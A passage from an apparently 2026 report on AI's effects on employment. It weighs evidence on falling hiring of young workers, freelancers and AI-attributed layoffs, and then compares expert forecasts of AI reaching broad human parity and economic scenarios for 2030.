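The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than before, in both exposed and other jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it as a helper. Base pay hardly changed, so employment has changed before pay, the reverse of the order Imas expects. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and employers are slow to cut wages.

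Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of this, and some of their checks weaken the result. Exposed jobs usually need a degree, and when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young graduates, but it understates AI's effect if AI harms graduates because it is good at what universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2 points in a national survey and 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, where AI is strong, the two sources show similar gaps, at 21 and 23 points.

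The most serious objection is that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its launch. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which estimates the risk in each occupation from American unemployment insurance claims. The risk closely followed interest rates, and once Frank and colleagues allowed for rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. They also point to "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts made for ordinary financial reasons.

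Unemployment claims are a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because a graduate who never got a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. This evidence is harder to rebut than the claims data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed in the pandemic and were back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. Those occupations have since fallen about 17 points below that position, including during a period when interest rates were falling. Frank's job histories end in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents, so they can't be used to tell whether the later decline has a different cause.

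AI probably accounts for part of the fall in hiring of young office workers since 2022, but the early part of the decline had another cause. Differences between American states also suggest that AI has had an effect. Employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least.

### Freelancers

Clients on freelance platforms can switch to AI from one job to the next without dismissing anyone, so the effects should appear there early. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of what happened after text and image generators appeared. Demirci and colleagues found 21% fewer postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, compared with more manual work, and 17% fewer for image creation. Hui and colleagues found that artists lost jobs and earnings. In a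 study by Teutloff and colleagues, demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning gained work, while beginners in the same fields lost it.

Individual freelancers' losses look smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an estimate that freelancers in exposed writing work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT, which implies that pay per job fell by only about 3%. Translators' earnings also fell without much change in prices. The 2% and the 21% come from different studies, but both could be right if some freelancers left. Suppose 100 writers share 1,000 jobs, and 210 of the jobs disappear. If 19 writers leave, the other 81 get nearly ten jobs each, compared with ten before.

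Experience seems to protect employees, but it did not protect freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than other freelancers and may have lost the most. This may be because a senior employee also knows the firm's history and customers, while a client who buys one article from a freelancer pays only for the article.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, of whom 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing work or demand for people. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Thirty interviews are too few to measure a market, but they show how a designer can become more productive while demand for his work falls.

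Upwork, the largest source of contrary evidence, reports that image and video generators have not reduced demand for illustration, image editing or video editing. In *In-Demand Skills 2026*, Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) found that freelancers' earnings from American clients rose between 2024 and 2025 by 329% for AI video generation and editing and by 95% for AI image work.

Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the report gives no figure for ordinary illustration. Its method has limits too:

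- A comparison with 2024 misses any work that disappeared in 2023, when the first image and text generators were already in use.
- The 329% may start from a small base. Upwork included skills with at least $100,000 of earnings, and a skill that just qualified after growing that fast would have earned about $23,000 the year before.
- Total earnings can hold steady while fewer people share them.
- The data stop in December 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete very few projects.

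The platform studies and Upwork's report are therefore compatible. Demand could have dropped when the generators arrived and then stayed level, with more of the remaining work going to people who use AI. None of these studies covers chemists or biologists. The backlog of untested ideas in laboratories suggests that demand for people who can run experiments has held up, though hiring figures might contradict this inference.

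### Layoffs

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count covers only announced cuts, so it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms don't refill, and it includes any cuts that companies blamed on AI for appearances. Such announcements also vary widely from month to month. A separate count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas was 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, although AI did not become less capable in October.

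According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), Goldman estimated statistically earlier this year that AI replacing workers had cut American job growth by about 25,000 a month, while AI that helps workers had added about 9,000. The net reduction of 16,000 a month is roughly 0.1% of American payroll jobs a year. Data centre construction has risen 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022, though builders will lose that work when the sites are finished.

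Some occupations have fared much worse. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Goldman sees weakness in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of technology, and that employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend. Workers whom Goldman classified as probably displaced by AI since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. The underlying survey has no question about whether AI caused a dismissal, so Goldman inferred this from the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position.

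Employers' answers suggest that AI is a minor cause of job cuts. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 2026. Among those that use AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of employers without AI that had made cuts. Of the AI users that cut staff, 9% said AI played a major part and 24% said it played a minor part. Where AI played a part, 47% of employers said inexperienced staff had suffered more than experienced staff, and 9% said the opposite.

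Hiring expectations are worse for entry-level workers. In a survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), most firms expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31.3% expected to hire fewer entry-level workers and 5.5% expected to hire more. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) report in *AI impact on employment 2026* that AI's net effect on staffing in S&P Global's worldwide business survey has turned negative, with the share of firms that cut staff because of AI exceeding the share that added staff by 5 percentage points.

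### Why small totals fit more than one view

People who expect AI to replace most workers can argue that firms have hardly started using it. Many businesses still apply off-the-shelf tools to isolated tasks, and if AI cut jobs by 4% at firms that employ a quarter of all workers, total employment would fall by only 1%. But in the OECD survey, firms that use AI cut staff about as often as firms that don't, which is evidence against the idea that job losses look small only because few firms use AI. The similar rates could still be due to limited use within those firms. Growing firms may also adopt AI sooner, which would hide its effect on jobs.

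Those who doubt that parity will displace people can explain the same totals by rising demand. Suppose clients order 100 pictures, each of which takes an illustrator ten hours, and AI then halves both the hours and the price. If clients now order 250 pictures, illustrators work 1,250 hours instead of 1,000. If they order only 150, the hours fall to 750. Total hours rise only if orders grow by a larger factor than output per hour. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, which found that employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI does the work itself.

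A third possibility is that AI reduces hiring first, because a firm can have reason to stop recruiting before it has reason to dismiss anyone. Suppose a trained designer costs $60,000 a year, and AI could do the same work, including the cost of checking it, for $75,000 this year, $65,000 next year and $55,000 the year after. Keeping a designer it already employs saves the firm $15,000 this year and $5,000 next year. But recruiting and training a new one costs $25,000, which is more than the $20,000 she would save over those two years. The firm therefore leaves a vacancy unfilled now but has no reason to lay off its current designer until the third year.

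The payroll data look like the first two years of this example, but the OECD's figures fit less well. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* reports that among employers that cut staff because of AI, 38% froze hiring, 28% dismissed people and 31% did both, so more than half were already dismissing people.

If AI is cheap enough, firms may dismiss staff without freezing hiring first. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers cost 70% of a human wage. Human employment falls by a net 12 people or so, 5 because AI wins the openings and 7 because firms dismiss staff. By that logic, the lack of extra departures from exposed jobs suggests that AI isn't yet much cheaper than an experienced employee for the whole job. That could change abruptly. Imas and colleagues describe an economy in which unemployment rises slowly for a while and then jumps.

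### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Hiring falls most at the firms that spend most on AI, and the national effect grows as others catch up |
| Cheaper work raises demand | The price of a picture, article or program falls, and the number sold rises by a larger factor |
| Vacancies go first | Dismissals of experienced staff rise in the occupations where hiring fell earlier |
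| Interest rates, not AI | Hiring in exposed jobs recovers when rates fall, even at firms that use AI heavily |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like monthly records of every employee, with age and occupation, but even those wouldn't identify which employers use AI. ADP hides the identity of its client firms, so the researchers couldn't link payrolls to each firm's AI spending and had to compare whole states instead. The rise in long-term interest rates of about a percentage point since early 2026 also complicates the interest-rate test.

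The biggest gap in the evidence is data on prices. Freelance platforms have data on what each client paid, how many pieces the client ordered and often how many hours the work took, but Upwork published only growth in total earnings. For illustration work, the most useful figures would be the number of commissions, the price of each and the number of illustrators who received them, starting in 2021, before image generators reached the market.

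## When experts expect broad parity

Estimates of when AI will reach broad parity with humans, drawn from surveys, forecasting panels and extrapolated trends, range from 2028 to the end of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because the questions they answer define parity differently.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. The table shows the date by which the researchers, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

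| Year of survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 survey's dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The survey team published them in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the team invites people who publish at academic venues and those companies now publish less.

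If an occupation is just a set of tasks, the two dates should almost coincide. The team randomly assigned people to the two questions, so differences between the groups can't explain the gap. The questions that came before each one may explain some of it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

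People may also overlook tasks that become important only once AI does the others. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave even odds that AI could do three of his tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, but he expected his job to last a handful of years longer. He reasoned that if AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. A question about "every task" includes those follow-ups, but a researcher who answers it by imagining a list of tasks may leave them out.

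The occupation dates are also less reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the occupation date was 93 years ahead, so it depended heavily on the curves that Grace's team fitted to the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting these curves and combining them both require judgement. Grace's team combines them by averaging. Suppose six of ten researchers are certain that an event will happen in 2040 and the other four are certain of 2150. The average probability reaches 60% in 2040, so that is the group's date. If two of the six switch to 2150, the group's date jumps to 2150.

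Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, researchers asked for the chance that AI could do every task by certain years put that milestone 34 years away, while those asked when the chance would reach certain levels put it 17 years away.

### Panels and individual forecasters

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute's own definition of AGI measures AI against a 90th-percentile professional. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction.

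These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the dates without that assumption are later. With a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

As worded, this threshold is easier to reach than "every task", because it leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the remaining tasks and lets it cost up to five times as much as a person. Yet the panel's date is later than the researchers' 2042. This may be because most of the panel has to agree that the threshold has been met, which could take years after the event, or because the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who could be more sceptical than people who build AI.

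In an earlier question, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of progress by 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises this step. A panellist who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case might expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it "rapid progress", without thinking that rapid progress has a 25% chance.

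Other forecasters expect parity much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on growth in computing power centre on the 2030s. Participants in a yearly forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance that minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, will exist by 2028. He compares AI with an ordinary person, not a professional, as in the minimal AGI stage of the model he published with Imas and Koh.

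FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares when more than a dozen forecasters and the forecasting platform Metaculus expect AI to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this definition of the threshold only loosely fits what some of them forecast. Several moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly.

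Some forecasts don't specify a threshold. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Benaich scores his predictions every year, and he rated two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. He will have trouble scoring this one because it has already come true by Brockman's loose usage but is probably decades early by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

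Most forecasts of specific AI abilities have predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions made over the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. In 2023, AI researchers thought a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, was more than ten years away. According to Faisal's *ARC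 Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later.

That record is a reason to bring the later dates forward, but it is weaker evidence about occupations than about tests, because solutions to programming problems and proofs are unusually easy to check.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

A forecaster can also extend a trend. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that the best score on the Remote Labor Index doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. That is just over four doublings in 13 months, which is close to the claimed rate so far.

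The score can't keep doubling at this rate for much longer. One more doubling would take it to 83% in February 2027, and the next would take it to 165% in May, or 396 projects when there are only 240.

Success rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again when only the hardest projects are left. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of successes to failures grows at a steady rate. Between October 2025 and November 2026 this ratio rose from 0.026 to 0.70, doubling about every 2.7 months. The table extends three curves, each drawn through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores.

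| Curve | July 2026 (actual score 15.8%) | February 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 17% | 79% | 550%, which is impossible |
| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 20% | 60% | 94% |
| S-curve levelling off at 60% | 24% | 51% | 59% |

The two S-curves are fairly close in February but 35 points apart by November 2027, and the scores so far aren't enough to tell which ceiling is right. The best score rose faster after July than before, so the curve hasn't started to flatten. There are also only three data points, and a single release can move the latest one a long way, as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

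If later scores followed the curve that ends at 100%, that curve would give a reasonable estimate of when AI would match freelancers on these 240 projects. Scores would flatten near the top even if AI's ability kept growing steadily. The curve wouldn't show how well AI does work outside the index, such as talking to clients, or how soon clients would switch to AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

How fast people switch matters as much for the economy as what AI can do. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, calculate what the American economy would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They give no probabilities. Their model separates cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, from all others, which AI doesn't affect directly. Roughly,

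rise in productivity = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task.

In the "substantial" scenario, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The last factor, the gain per task, is a logarithm, so 0.45 means that AI makes the work about 57% more productive. GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity, because higher returns attract investment and the economy ends up with 14% more capital.

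| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
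| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of all tasks and that people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. The extreme scenario therefore requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years, while the modest one requires less than a threefold increase. Greater ability alone wouldn't be enough to reach the extreme scenario. If AI became that capable but people used it at only the modest scenario's rate, it would do 10% of all tasks, less than in the substantial scenario.

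Labour's share falls because the pay for an automated task goes to whoever owns the machines. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27% of what workers used to do, which alone would cut labour's share from 60% to about 44%. The remaining human tasks become more valuable and capital becomes more expensive, but these smaller effects nearly cancel out. Because the economy is a third larger, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, and capital income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income, and they know of no transfer on that scale made in response to new technology.

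Unemployment rises because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, and because employers cut pay slowly. If pay adjusted immediately, it would fall by 42% in cognitive occupations, and unemployment there would be only 2.6%. If it adjusted very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robots, so the 34% gain for other workers would shrink if machines learned to do physical work. It also assumes that AI research has only a small effect on growth, which Korinek and colleagues call a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the paper considered the extreme case more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show.

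Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks. The median respondent expected it to do so at six of them by 2030, and the answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. But 40% said AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery, while 39% expected one by 2030.

Economists expect much less growth than in the extreme scenario, even if AI advances quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts expected growth of around 4% a year if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build and firms are slow to adopt new tools. The extreme scenario requires 56% more capital by 2030 than there would be without AI. When Korinek and colleagues assume that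 investment responds only a third as strongly, GDP is 21% higher than without AI, but average pay is 9% lower instead of 10% higher.
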